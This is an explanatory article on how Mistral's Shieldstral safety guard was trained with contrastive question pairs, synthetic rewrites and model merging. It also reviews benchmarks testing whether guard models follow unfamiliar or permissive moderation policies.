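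Calvi and colleagues chose Shieldstral's training examples to prevent this failure. Of the 54.1 million examples, 45.2 million are text from public datasets, 4.4 million are synthetic text and 4.5 million include images.

### One format for every dataset

Publicly available safety datasets label text in different ways. Some mark each text as safe or unsafe, while others list the categories it violates. For each dataset, the researchers designed a processor, a set of rules that converts its labels into the instruction, query and document format that operators later use.

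Turning labels into questions removes many of the conflicts between datasets. Suppose one dataset marks a rude comment as toxic, and another, which covers only harassment, marks a similar comment as harmless. A model with a single "unsafe" label would have to learn contradictory answers. With separate questions, the model can correctly answer "yes" to "Is this comment toxic?" and "no" to "Does this comment harass anyone?"

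Each question concerns a specific category, safety in general, or whether a response is a refusal. A language model paraphrased the instructions, and each training example gets one of the wordings at random. The processors also vary how the document marks the speakers in a conversation, using brackets, tags, bold type or no labels. If each dataset had only one wording, the model could recognise the dataset from it. If that dataset contained mostly harmful texts, the model could then answer "yes" without using the rest of the request.

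Varying how policies are presented in training doesn't ensure that a model uses them, though. Song and colleagues shuffled the order and labels of the policies in their training prompts, which raised the average F1 of their 7-billion-parameter model by 7.2 points but lowered its PSS on unfamiliar policies by 9.7 points.

The instructions also give each source a level of strictness:

| Level | Kinds of data | Intended effect |
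|---|---|---|
| Strict | Jailbreak attempts, image safety | Flag subtle harms |
| Moderate | General safety, hate speech, toxicity | Balance misses and false alarms |
| Lenient | Response quality, dialogue moderation | Flag only clear harm |

These levels help when two datasets use the same question but have different thresholds for a violation. If a borderline insult counts as a violation in one dataset and not in the other, training on identical requests would push the insult's score towards 0.5. With "moderate" in one instruction and "lenient" in the other, the model can learn both answers.

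But the level belongs to a whole dataset, and *Shieldstral* describes no step that relabels the same text under a stricter or looser standard. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, did take that step for a text guard with 9 billion parameters. They wrote a moderate policy for each of seven harms, then made two kinds of changes:

- **Strictness:** They wrote four more versions of each policy, from very permissive to very strict, by adding or removing prohibitions and exceptions.
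- **Definitions:** For some harms, they made three to five further variants of each version, for example by removing one group from the list that a hate speech policy protects.

The training data contained the same texts relabelled under each policy, so a text might break one hate speech policy and comply with another that differed by a few words. The model could not get both examples right just by recognising that the topic was hate speech. On policies and texts held back from training, its F1 was 91% for hate speech and 73% for harassment.

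### The same text with different questions

Most of the training against the shortcut consists of contrastive pairs, which here have the same content but different questions and opposite answers. Take an invented message: "Old people are too slow for our walking club." Suppose a public dataset labels it as an insult aimed at older people. It could then produce these training rows, each with a randomly chosen instruction:

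| Query | Answer | What the query tests |
|---|---|---|
| Is this message unsafe? | Yes | Safety in general |
| Does this content insult anyone? | Yes | The labelled category |
| Does this content insult older people? | Yes | The category and the target group |
| Does this content encourage self-harm? | No | A different category |
| Does this content insult immigrants? | No | A different target group |

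A model that only detected harm would answer "yes" to all five questions and get two wrong. The question about immigrants is the hardest because the message is an insult, but not one aimed at immigrants.

The researchers also pair safe texts with general questions about harm, for which the answer is "no". Without these pairs, the answer to "Is this message unsafe?" would always be "yes" in the training data, and a model could learn the opposite shortcut of answering from the question alone.

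This method produces far more "no" rows than "yes" rows, because each text violates only a few of the dataset's categories. If the dataset had ten other categories and six other target groups, the message about the walking club could produce 16 "no" rows and three "yes" rows. A model that always answered "no" would be right on 84% of them. To balance the answers, the researchers duplicate the "yes" rows and paraphrase the instruction and question in each copy. Five copies of each "yes" row would give 15 "yes" rows.

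Earlier guards used simpler versions of this idea. For some unsafe images, *UnsafeBench* (2024) listed only irrelevant categories in the prompt and changed the answer to "safe", as Llama Guard's training did for text. The UnsafeBench researchers first checked that each image violated none of the listed categories.

That check matters because a missing label doesn't always mean that the harm is absent. In Llama Guard's taxonomy, Inan and colleagues count content as criminal planning only if it fits none of the other harm types. A plan to attack someone therefore gets the violence label but not the criminal planning label. If a processor treated the missing label as evidence that the harm was absent, it would create a row that pairs the question of whether the text plans a crime with the wrong answer, "no".

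### Rewriting safe text

Most public datasets contain only broad, easy distinctions, such as between an insult and encouragement of self-harm, but an operator may need finer ones. Calvi and colleagues therefore had a language model write new examples that separate sibling categories, which are closely related categories under the same heading. The categories come from their merged taxonomy, which has 73 leaf categories (the most specific ones) under 11 top-level classes.

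Each example takes four steps:

1. The language model receives a safe text, a target category and a sibling category, with a description of both.
2. It rewrites the text to violate the target category but not the sibling.
3. In the same output, it writes a question about the target, for which the answer is "yes", and one about the sibling, for which the answer is "no". The prompt asks for varied phrasing.
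4. The researchers' software adds a question about each category above the target in the tree, also with the answer "yes".

The message about the walking club could also have come from this process. Suppose the safe text was "Our walking club meets on Tuesdays", the target was insults and the sibling was harassment. In this example both belong to a heading called personal abuse, which is invented, within the real top-level class of hate, discrimination and harassment. The rewrite would produce four rows:

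| Query | Answer | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Does this text belittle a person or group? | Yes | Insults, the target |
| Does this text show someone repeatedly pestering another person? | No | Harassment, the sibling |
| Is this text personally abusive? | Yes | Personal abuse, the parent |
| Does this text contain hate, discrimination or harassment? | Yes | The top-level class |

The parent questions triple the number of "yes" rows without another call to the language model. They also teach the model to account for how broad a question is. The message belongs to the wider class that includes harassment, though it is not harassment in the narrow sense. If every rewrite produced four rows, the 4.4 million synthetic examples would require about 1.1 million rewrites.

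The target can also be a broader category, with another category at the same level as its sibling, so broad questions get some "no" answers too. For conversations, the language model receives the user's prompt as context and rewrites only the response. A simpler version of the language model's instructions calls for any kind of unsafe content and a single question about safety in general.

Starting from safe text keeps the topics of harmful and harmless examples similar. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of adapting guards to local language use, shows the problem this avoids. People labelled 882 prompts from one of its sources as safe and only 48 as unsafe. The other source had 968 safe texts and 621 unsafe ones. A guard trained on this mixture might learn to recognise the second source instead of harm. The researchers therefore had a model write three unsafe variants of each of the 882 safe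 prompts.

A rewrite can fail if the two sibling categories overlap. Shieldstral's training taxonomy has only two leaf categories for privacy, "Privacy Violation" and "Personal Information Related". It is hard to write a text that exposes personal information without violating someone's privacy. If the language model failed to do this, the "no" row would be wrong. The researchers required the categories in their test taxonomy to be disjoint, but built the training taxonomy for broad coverage.

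The way a model learns from contrastive pairs may also matter. Shieldstral's training treats the two halves of a pair as separate examples, each with its own loss. Song and colleagues added a loss that compares the two halves directly:

pair loss = max(0, m − (s_block − s_pass))

Here s_block is the model's score for "unsafe" under a policy that forbids the image, s_pass is its score for the same image under a policy that allows it, and m is the target gap between the two scores. If m were 0.5 and the scores were 0.7 and 0.6, the loss would be 0.4. The loss is zero only when s_block exceeds s_pass by at least m.

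Training on the pairs without this pair loss lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 from 72.9% to 59.2%, while training with it raised the average to 76.9%. This result may not apply to Shieldstral, because the pair training used only 3,816 examples and a different kind of policy prompt. Shieldstral's synthetic examples greatly improved its performance on unfamiliar policies without a pair loss, but *Shieldstral* does not report whether adding one would have helped further.

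### Images

A language model can rewrite a safe sentence as an unsafe one, but it can't do this to a photograph. Public datasets of unsafe images are also fewer and smaller than those of unsafe text. Calvi and colleagues therefore varied the questions rather than the images. They combined datasets of images that violate a moderation policy, datasets of safe images, and general object-recognition datasets. The general datasets supply many harmless images and questions unrelated to moderation.

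A language model wrote the roughly 2,000 question wordings for 14 visual categories covering sexual content, violence, hate and illegal content. About 30% of the wordings are inverse, meaning that "yes" is the answer for safe content. For a photograph of a fight, the answer is "no" if the question is whether the image is safe from violence. Like contrastive pairs, inverse questions penalise a model that answers "yes" to anything harmful. The share of training examples with an inverse question may differ from the share of wordings.

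The researchers also had a language model pair images with near-miss questions about sibling categories. They then found and removed mislabelled examples with a reranker that accepts images. They set looser cut-offs for violations, which are rare in the data, than for the plentiful harmless images.

When an image comes with text, the processors can generate questions about the image, the text or both together. The combination counts as unsafe if either part is unsafe. This rule misses cases where a harmless picture and a harmless sentence are dangerous together. For example, someone might attach a photo of bleach and ammonia and ask whether it is fine to mix the two products. Neither part is necessarily unsafe alone, so the rule would label the combination safe.

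*SingGuard* created such examples by splitting a harmful request between an image and a text that each look harmless. Shieldstral's data lacks these examples, which may help explain its poor result in He and colleagues' test of physical tasks, where the danger came from the combination of scene and instruction.

### Filtering the labels

All of these methods depend on the original labels being right, and many of those labels are wrong. *Protect* (2025), a paper on guards for businesses, criticises public datasets for labels based on keywords, which ignore context. Such a label might mark "I could murder a pizza" as violent. To remove these errors from the public text data, Calvi and colleagues had an openly available language model judge the examples again. They deleted examples where the model disagreed with the dataset, either on whether the text was safe or on a particular category.

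This filter can also delete correctly labelled examples. If a dataset's human labellers recognised a coded insult and the language model did not, the filter removes the example. Shieldstral's training data then reflects the filtering model's judgement, including its blind spots. The deleted examples are also likely to include many borderline ones, which are the most useful for learning where a boundary lies.

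*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared a language model's hate speech labels with people's labels on about 7,800 texts and found that 13.6% differed. The model had a precision of 81.7% and a recall of 91.8%, which imply that in about 70% of the disagreements, the model called the text hateful and people did not. A filter that removed texts where this model disagreed with the human label would therefore mostly delete texts that people considered acceptable but that resemble hate speech. A guard needs those examples to avoid false alarms.

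Another filtering model might err in the opposite direction. The review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes research in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too little content as abusive, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 labelled too much. These tendencies persisted across datasets and prompts. *Shieldstral* does not name its filtering model or report how many examples that model removed, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

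The filter could also weaken the distinction between strictness levels. A strict dataset and a lenient one differ mainly in their labels for borderline texts. If the filtering model applied one standard to both, it would delete the examples that make them different. Giving the model each dataset's definitions would reduce this risk, but the paper does not specify what instructions the model received.

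Other teams tried to keep some of the disputed examples. The *SingGuard* team had several models relabel ambiguous examples and kept those on which the models agreed. On a set labelled by people, this process was more than 90% accurate at separating safe from unsafe. Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model label texts under two wordings of a policy, then had people review the texts where the labels differed. Human review takes much longer, and reviewing just 1% of Shieldstral's public text examples would require 452,000 judgements. Mistral acknowledges in its model card that some bias and noise remain in both the public and the synthetic data after filtering.

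### Training three versions and merging them

Mistral trained Shieldstral with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that changes a model without adjusting all of its parameters. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and learns a correction, the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, training adjusts only 96,000 numbers, about 1% as many. Mistral has not published the sizes it used. After training, the correction can be added to W, so the finished model is no larger or slower.

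Calvi and colleagues applied LoRA to the language model but not to the vision encoder. They also trained a version by adjusting all of the language model's parameters. This version's F1 was 87.8% on a standard safety dataset, compared with 87.1% for LoRA. On their own set of detailed categories, it scored 83.9% and LoRA scored 84.4%. Because the scores were so close, they chose LoRA, which takes less compute to train.

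The synthetic examples improved the model's handling of unfamiliar policies but slightly lowered its score on ordinary safety data. The researchers therefore trained one model with the synthetic examples and one without. They merged the two with a general-purpose model that follows instructions:

| Model | Weight | Purpose in the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on public and synthetic data | 0.6 | Telling similar policies apart |
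| Trained on public data only | 0.3 | Keeping results on ordinary safety data |
| Ministral 3 3B Instruct | 0.1 | Following instructions in general |

Merging combines the parameters of several models into one set. The simplest way is a weighted average, but Mistral used spherical linear interpolation (SLERP). It treats the parameters of each model as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions. For two arrows a and b at an angle Ω, the result is

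slerp(a, b; t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) ÷ sin Ω] × a + [sin(tΩ) ÷ sin Ω] × b

where t runs from 0, which gives only a, to 1, which gives only b. An ordinary average can shorten the arrows. If two arrows of length 1 are at right angles, their average has a length of only 0.71, while SLERP keeps the length at 1. The problem is worst when the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, as *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) explains. That paper uses an ordinary weighted average when they are nearly parallel.

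Shieldstral's three models all descend from the same base model, so their parameter vectors are probably close to parallel. If the angle between two of them is 10 degrees, an equal merge by SLERP multiplies each model's parameters by 0.502, while an ordinary average multiplies them by 0.5. Using SLERP instead of an ordinary average therefore probably matters much less than how much weight each model gets.

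SLERP joins only two models at a time, and with three the result can depend on the order, as *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) points out. Mistral merged the models in pairs but has not published the order. *Querit-Reranker* (2026), a paper on search rerankers, gives a rule for turning a list of weights into successive merges. At each step, t is the new model's weight divided by the sum of all the weights so far. With Shieldstral's weights in the order of the table, the calculation would be:

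1. Merge the two safety models with t = 0.3 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3) ≈ 0.33.
2. Merge the result with the instruction-following model at t = 0.1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.1.

With ordinary averages, these two steps would give exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With SLERP they give approximately those proportions.

Merging lets researchers adjust the balance between the models without retraining. Otherwise, they would have to change the share of synthetic examples and retrain for each new mixture. But *Shieldstral* reports only one three-way merge, so there is no published evidence that 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are the best weights.

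### The harm taxonomies behind the questions

An operator can ask Shieldstral any yes-or-no question, but harm taxonomies shaped most of its training questions. The public datasets came with their own categories, the synthetic text followed the tree of 73 categories, and the image questions covered 14 categories. In its announcement, Mistral contrasts this training with learning a fixed set of policy labels. The model learned from questions in many wordings and at several levels of detail, but people still chose which harms to include and which distinctions to teach.

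The taxonomy has 15 leaf categories for hate, discrimination and harassment and 13 for criminal activity, but only two for privacy. The synthetic data can therefore include many contrasts between kinds of abuse but very few between kinds of privacy violation. An operator may want to separate a leaked home address from a leaked medical record, but the taxonomy does not distinguish them.

The training data gives even less direct support for rules unrelated to harm. It includes questions about refusals and some general questions about images, but none of the 73 categories is likely to teach the difference between a post that offers a cheat for a video game and one that complains about cheaters. *SingGuard* addresses this problem by having a language model invent rules outside its taxonomy, such as a ban on certain behaviour in a sports setting, and then labelling content under them. With Shieldstral,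 the operator of a gaming forum depends on the model applying what it learned about insults, threats and fraud to a distinction it may not have been trained on.

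## Does the model follow a policy it has not seen?

A policy can group familiar harms in unfamiliar ways, for example by putting kidnapping and assault in separate categories. It can also allow something that a guard learned to treat as unsafe. Mistral tested Shieldstral on unfamiliar groupings, and it did well. Other researchers tested other models on policies that allow what is normally forbidden, and most of those models did badly.

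### Mistral's test

For this test, Mistral's researchers wrote a second taxonomy, separate from the one used for the synthetic training data. It has 52 leaf categories in 26 groups under 12 top-level classes. The researchers wrote one fixed question by hand for each of these 90 entries.

The test taxonomy divides content differently from the training taxonomy. It sorts sexual material by consent, while the training taxonomy sorts it mainly by how explicit it is. Hate and harassment have 15 leaf categories in training and four in the test. Privacy has two in training and four in the test: disclosure of personal information, doxxing (publishing someone's private details, usually to expose them to harassment), trade secrets and identity theft.

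The test texts come in pairs, which the researchers made in four steps:

1. A language model receives a harmless text, a target category and a sibling category.
2. It rewrites the text twice. Both versions are unsafe, but only one belongs to the target category.
3. The researchers attach the target category's question to both versions, so the correct answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other.
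4. A different language model checks each example, and the researchers discard those that fail.

In one pair, the harmless text is a query about whether people can control gravity with their minds. One rewrite describes physical violence and the other a kidnapping, and the question for both is about physical harm. Shieldstral's synthetic training pairs instead each had one text and two questions.

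A guard that detected harm perfectly but ignored the question would flag both texts in every pair. On 100 pairs, it would raise 200 flags, 100 of them correct, giving a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. If the pairs are balanced, only an F1 well above 66.7% shows that a guard is using the question.

The researchers generated the test with different language models and source texts from those used for the training data, so Shieldstral could not do well just by recognising one model's writing style. But their instructions for the "no" texts made the test easier. They told the language model, "Do NOT mention, reference, or include ANY terms related to" the target category. A kidnapping text written this way should contain no words about violence, so a guard could often answer correctly by checking whether the text is on the question's topic.

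Applying real policies takes finer judgement than that, such as distinguishing a news report about violence from a text that promotes it. Mistral's pairs contain no harmless texts of this kind. The checking step probably makes the test easier too, because it removes examples on which two language models disagree, and those are likely to include the most ambiguous ones.

The paper also words what should be one fixed question in two ways. The question in its illustration is about "any form of deliberate physical harm", which might reasonably cover kidnapping. The appendix has "Does this message contain physical violence or assault?" instead, which makes "no" much easier to defend.

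### How the guards scored

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B had the highest F1, at 94.1%. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 scored 91.8% and Shieldstral 91.3%, a difference too small to matter much. Shieldstral came within three points of the OpenAI model, which is nearly seven times its size. Mistral ran the OpenAI and Nvidia models with their reasoning set to high, so Shieldstral also used much less computation per question.

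*Shieldstral* also gives a score for nearly all of the 90 questions. The table shows three of the 14 questions about psychological and political harm, and its last column is a simple average of all 14, calculated from the published scores. OmniGuard is a 7-billion-parameter guard that accepts several kinds of media.

| Guard | Defamation | Election misinformation | State security | Average of 14 questions |
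|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 67.6% | 94.6% | 91.1% | 91% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 92.8% | 91.6% | 90.9% | 90% |
| Shieldstral | 91.9% | 92.9% | 74.4% | 89% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 67.2% | 94.2% | 69.0% | 86% |
| Nvidia's earlier 8B guard | 74.0% | 91.3% | 93.2% | 79% |
| Qwen3Guard | 39.3% | 78.4% | 81.9% | 67% |
| OmniGuard | 74.4% | 91.5% | 45.8% | 56% |
| WildGuard | 50.0% | 62.9% | 54.0% | 53% |
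| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 92.2% | 7.7% | 28% |
| PolyGuard | 20.1% | 44.9% | 51.6% | 22% |

The fixed-category guards scored low, but they may still be good at detecting harm. WildGuard, for example, cannot identify which of two unsafe texts the question is about. A guard that flagged 56% of the texts in balanced pairs regardless of the question would have an F1 of about 53%, which is WildGuard's average. Llama Guard 4 did very well on election misinformation and very badly on state security, as you would expect from a guard whose categories cover some of these subjects and not others.

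ShieldGemma is a more informative comparison because its average is within three points of Shieldstral's, even though its training was far smaller and narrower. It is a larger model, but its score suggests that a guard can do fairly well on this test without millions of contrastive examples. A general-purpose model might also do well. Mistral compared Shieldstral only with other guards and reports no score for the instruction-following version of Ministral 3 3B on its own, so it is hard to tell how much of the 91.3% comes from safety training and how much from a general ability to answer questions about a text.

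Even the strongest guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, scored 67.6% on defamation, close to the score for flagging everything. It may have treated unsubstantiated claims, the sibling category, as defamation too.

Shieldstral scored lower on questions about a broad category than on questions about the narrower ones within it. It scored 92.2% on espionage and 95.3% on terrorism, but only 74.4% on state security, which contains both. It scored 90.8% on genocide and 91.9% on violent threats, but 72.6% on mass violence, the category above them. The larger guard showed the same pattern in another category, with 90.1% on hate speech, 94.5% on discrimination and 65.0% on group attacks. The category names may partly explain the lower scores, since a violent threat against one person doesn't fit well under "mass violence". These results give operators a reason to test a broad question separately, even if the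 narrower ones work well.

### What each stage of training added

Mistral also measured how each stage of training changed the results, using a separate validation set. The same language models generated this set and the synthetic training data, so the set probably resembles the training data more than the main test does.

Before any safety training, the base model answered "no" to every question. It was right 37.8% of the time, so about 62% of the correct answers must be "yes". This set is therefore not balanced, and a model that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of

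2 × 0.622 × 1 ÷ (0.622 + 1) ≈ 77%

The published figures can also be used to estimate how often each version wrongly flagged a "no" item. For example, the version trained on public and synthetic data had a recall of 95.0% and a precision of 75.9%. If 622 of 1,000 items have the answer "yes", the model would catch about 591 of them. At 75.9% precision, it would raise about 779 flags in total, of which 188 would be false. It would therefore wrongly flag about 50% of the 378 "no" items.

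The accuracy figures for the trained versions fit a "yes" share of 64% slightly better than 62%, and with 64% the false alarm rate would be 53%. The last two columns of the table are approximate because they are calculated in this way from rounded figures.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms on "no" items | Average accuracy on "yes" and "no" items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
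| Always "yes" (calculated) | 62–64% | 100% | 77–78% | 100% | 50% |
| Public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 8% | 69% |
| Public and synthetic data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% | 50–53% | 71–73% |
| Final merged model | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% | 12–13% | 86–87% |

Mistral takes the F1 score of 61.1% as evidence that training on public data alone lets the model generalise to unseen policies. Always answering "yes" would score higher, so the precision is better evidence. About 91% of this version's flags were right, whereas flagging at random would have been right 62% to 64% of the time. So the model was clearly using the question, though it missed more than half of the violations.

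Adding the synthetic data raised F1 by 23.3 points, and merging raised it by only 4.3 more. Average accuracy, in the last column, rose by only two to four points with the synthetic data, because the model became much more likely to answer "yes", including on half of the texts where the correct answer was "no". Merging then raised average accuracy by about 14 points. F1 doesn't reflect this because most of the correct answers in the set are "yes", and it gives no credit for correctly answering "no".

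The synthetic data still has some use, since the version trained on it has a weight of 0.6 in the final model. All these figures also depend on the threshold of 0.5. The version with synthetic data may have ranked the texts well but scored them all too high, and a higher threshold would then have removed many of its false alarms. The version without it made the opposite mistake, so merging the two may mainly have shifted the scores so that 0.5 was a more suitable threshold. Results at several thresholds would show whether merging also improved the ranking, but the paper reports only one.

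The general-purpose model in the merge probably contributed little. When Mistral merged it with the synthetic-data version alone, at a weight of 0.1, precision stayed at 75.9% and F1 rose by only 0.2 points. The large fall in false alarms came after Mistral added the public-data version.

### No unfamiliar harms, no permissive policies

Mistral counts 10 of the 12 top-level classes in the test as having a counterpart in the training taxonomy, but by Mistral's own comparison, none of the 12 subjects is completely new. Property crime, cybercrime and drug crimes all correspond to one training class for criminal activity, whose 13 leaf categories include drugs, fraud and hacking.

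Mistral reports that no leaf category in the test matches a training category one-to-one, which supports its claim that the model did more than memorise labels. The result is good evidence that Shieldstral can apply new boundaries between known harms. But it provides little evidence of how the model handles rules unrelated to harm, such as a ban on off-topic reviews, because every test question is about a harm.

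The test also has no policy that permits content the model was trained to treat as unsafe. Mistral's case for Shieldstral depends on such policies, as in its example of the cybersecurity tool. Testing this would require the same text to violate one operator's policy and be acceptable under another's, but Mistral's pairs change the text and keep the policy fixed. An operator would describe the cybersecurity tool in the instruction field, which in the paper's example contains only a neutral request to evaluate whether the document matches the query.

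Several outside tests cover this harder case, but none included Shieldstral, so they can show only how other models perform and where a guard of this kind might fail. He et al. did test Shieldstral on choosing between four actions, but they used one standard set of rules throughout.

### Removing the rule that the content breaks

A simple test of whether a guard uses its policy is to delete the rule that some content breaks and keep the others. The policy now allows the content, so a guard that follows it should change its verdict from unsafe to safe.

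*LPG* reports this test on DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard designed to read custom policies, and on Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model half its size.

| Model | Verdict changed to safe after the broken rule was removed |
|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 82% |

DynaGuard's verdicts depended partly on its policy. With every rule deleted, all three models judged nearly all content safe. But when only the relevant rule was deleted, DynaGuard still judged the content unsafe about two thirds of the time. It seems to have learned to look for harm whenever it is given a list of rules, without always checking which harms the list covers. Some of those verdicts could be right if the content also broke another rule that the test's labels missed, but that is unlikely to explain most of them.

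The researchers conclude that specialised guard training had weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. Their comparison with Qwen3-4B doesn't establish this, because DynaGuard was trained from a different model. They would need to run the same test on that original model.

Shuffling the order of the rules, which should make no difference, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2% and Qwen3-4B's from 75.6% to 72.8%. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy barely changed. Asking Shieldstral about one rule at a time avoids this problem. An operator who lists several categories in the instruction might still run into it, and could check by rearranging the list.

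The "no" items in Mistral's test resemble rule removal, because the text is harmful but the question is about something else. On the validation set, the final Shieldstral wrongly flagged about 12% or 13% of those items, while DynaGuard still flagged 64% of content after the rule against it was removed. This is encouraging for Shieldstral, though the tasks differ. DynaGuard had to check the content against all the remaining rules, and Mistral's "no" texts did not use the vocabulary of the question.

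### Policies that contradict a model's training

Deleting a rule leaves the remaining rules conventional. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) went further by reversing some rules. They tested whether ten general-purpose models and three guards, including gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, change their verdicts when the policy changes, an ability they call steerability.

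Their ordinary policy covered five kinds of harm, including self-harm and sexual content, and treated neutral information about most of them as safe. They then wrote two altered versions:

- **Reversed:** Any mention of self-harm is safe, and any mention of sexual content is unsafe.
- **Strict:** Any mention of the five subjects is unsafe, so even asking where to find resources on self-harm breaks the policy.

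On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the altered policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the models changed about 5% on average.

When the researchers removed the policy, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of its level with the ordinary policy. The models had evidently already learned a similar definition of unsafe content. A guard can therefore do well on a test with a conventional policy without using the policy, so a test of policy-following needs rules that conflict with the guard's training.

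Most models could follow strange rules on neutral subjects. Under a policy that made only mentions of ball sports unsafe, most of them correctly classified over 95% of texts about sports and other everyday topics. Two guards, Llama Guard 4 and Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model, did much worse. The researchers then kept the ball-sports policy but switched to prompts that really were unsafe. These prompts did not violate the policy, but the Claude models and a small Cohere model called Tiny Aya got between 15% and 45% of them wrong.

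Alloula and colleagues then kept the definitions but asked the models to sort the prompts into "category 1" and "category 2" instead of "unsafe" and "safe". This more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed with the policy. Under the reversed policy, average accuracy on the multilingual prompts rose from 57.5% to 68.1%, about the same as under the ordinary policy. The models could apply the reversed rules once the labels no longer mentioned safety.

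Neutral wording can help, but not reliably. Under the strict policy, accuracy on the same prompts rose only from 54.1% to 55.9%, and it fell from 68.4% to 49.4% when the models judged prompts together with responses.

Shieldstral may have a small advantage in following unfamiliar policies because its system message does not mention safety. But most of its training questions described some harm, so the model may associate "yes" with harmful content anyway. An operator could check this by comparing the model's answers when a question asks whether a message is "unsafe" and when it describes the forbidden content in neutral words.

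Weng and colleagues found models much more flexible when a strict policy became lenient, but their test used records of AI agents' actions. Models' verdicts on self-harm and sexual content are probably harder to change, because safety training usually covers those subjects. The tests also differ in the share of verdicts that should change, so their results are not directly comparable.

A related experiment supports the view that habit is the problem. The researchers wrote 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024. In one, "LeBron" is a euphemism for masturbation, so a prompt that seems to be about a basketball player is about sex. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the models' F1 by an average of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models could use new information from the prompt when they had no firm belief about the subject. This also suggests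 that an operator could use Shieldstral's instruction field to explain a particular community's slang.

Image guards have similar trouble with permissive rules. Piao and colleagues included a policy that allowed every image in their test, so every flag was a mistake. ShieldGemma 2 passed only 44.9% of the images, and QwenGuard-7B passed 16.1%. In one example, the policy explicitly allowed historical and educational displays of guns, but QwenGuard still flagged a revolver in a museum-like display.

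Llama Guard passed every image under the permissive policy, but its F1 was 0% under three of the four stricter policies. It was passing almost everything rather than following each policy. A test that used only a permissive policy would have ranked it first.

### One image under several policies

A better test is the policy shift score (PSS) of Song and colleagues, which gives credit only if a guard judges the same image correctly under both a policy that allows it and one that forbids it.

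The benchmark PolicyShiftBench combines seven kinds of risk with settings such as medical education, journalism and family protection. For example, a policy for medical education allows nudity in an anatomical picture, while a policy for family protection forbids it. Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each kind of risk, and an image is unsafe if it breaks any of them.

To produce the correct answers, the researchers had three AI models record facts about each image, such as whether it showed nudity or a medical setting, and then applied each policy to those facts as a fixed rule. People who judged the images themselves agreed with these answers 88% to 90% of the time.

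One half of the benchmark uses policies from the same family as the training data for PolicyShiftGuard, the researchers' own guard, and the other half uses policies held back from that training. The difference matters only for PolicyShiftGuard, because the other models did not have that training.

| Model | PSS, familiar policies | PSS, held-back policies | F1, familiar policies | F1, held-back policies |
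|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 2.0% | 1.1% | 29.2% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.7% | 11.8% | 52.5% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.7% | 48.4% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 79.0% | 50.5% | 85.6% | 47.8% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 73.8% | 70.4% | 86.8% | 67.0% |

The 3-billion-parameter PolicyShiftGuard is the most relevant comparison for Shieldstral because the two are about the same size. After paired training, it did very well on familiar policies, but its F1 fell by nearly 38 points on policies held back from training. The 7-billion-parameter version's F1 fell by about 20 points. A small guard can evidently learn to switch between the policies in its training data without learning to follow policies in general.

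Shieldstral might follow unseen policies better than PolicyShiftGuard, because it was trained on millions of image examples rather than a few thousand. It would also need to consider only one question at a time instead of seven policies. But Mistral doesn't describe any training on images relabelled under different versions of a rule.

Size alone does not solve the problem. Qwen2.5-VL, a family of general-purpose models that accept images, had an average PSS of 4.8% at 7 billion parameters and 27.4% at 72 billion. Written reasoning raised the PSS of another Qwen model, with 35 billion parameters, from 18.6% to 29.8%, but increased the time per image from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds.

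### Rules about invented concepts

*SafePyramid*, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests unfamiliar policies in another way. At its hardest level, the researchers rewrote each policy using fictional concepts and defined them in the prompt. The policy doesn't use terms like fraud or privacy, so a guard can't rely on what it has already learned about them and has to apply the prompt's definitions to the conversation.

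The table shows how often each model got every rule in a policy right when it judged one rule at a time, as Shieldstral would.

| Model | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B | 26.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
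| DynaGuard-8B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These scores look very low partly because one mistake makes the whole policy count as wrong, and the policies with invented concepts have 33 rules on average. If a guard judged each rule correctly with probability q, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 33 right with probability q³³, so a score of 8.0% corresponds to a q of about 93%. The policies with independent rules have about 16 rules each, so gpt-oss-safeguard-120B's score of 46.5% corresponds to a q of about 95%.

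The larger guard's accuracy on a single question may fall by only two or three points when the concepts are new. But conversations in this test break only about a fifth of the rules, so always answering "no" would be right about 79% of the time. Against that baseline, 93% accuracy leaves a substantial number of mistakes.

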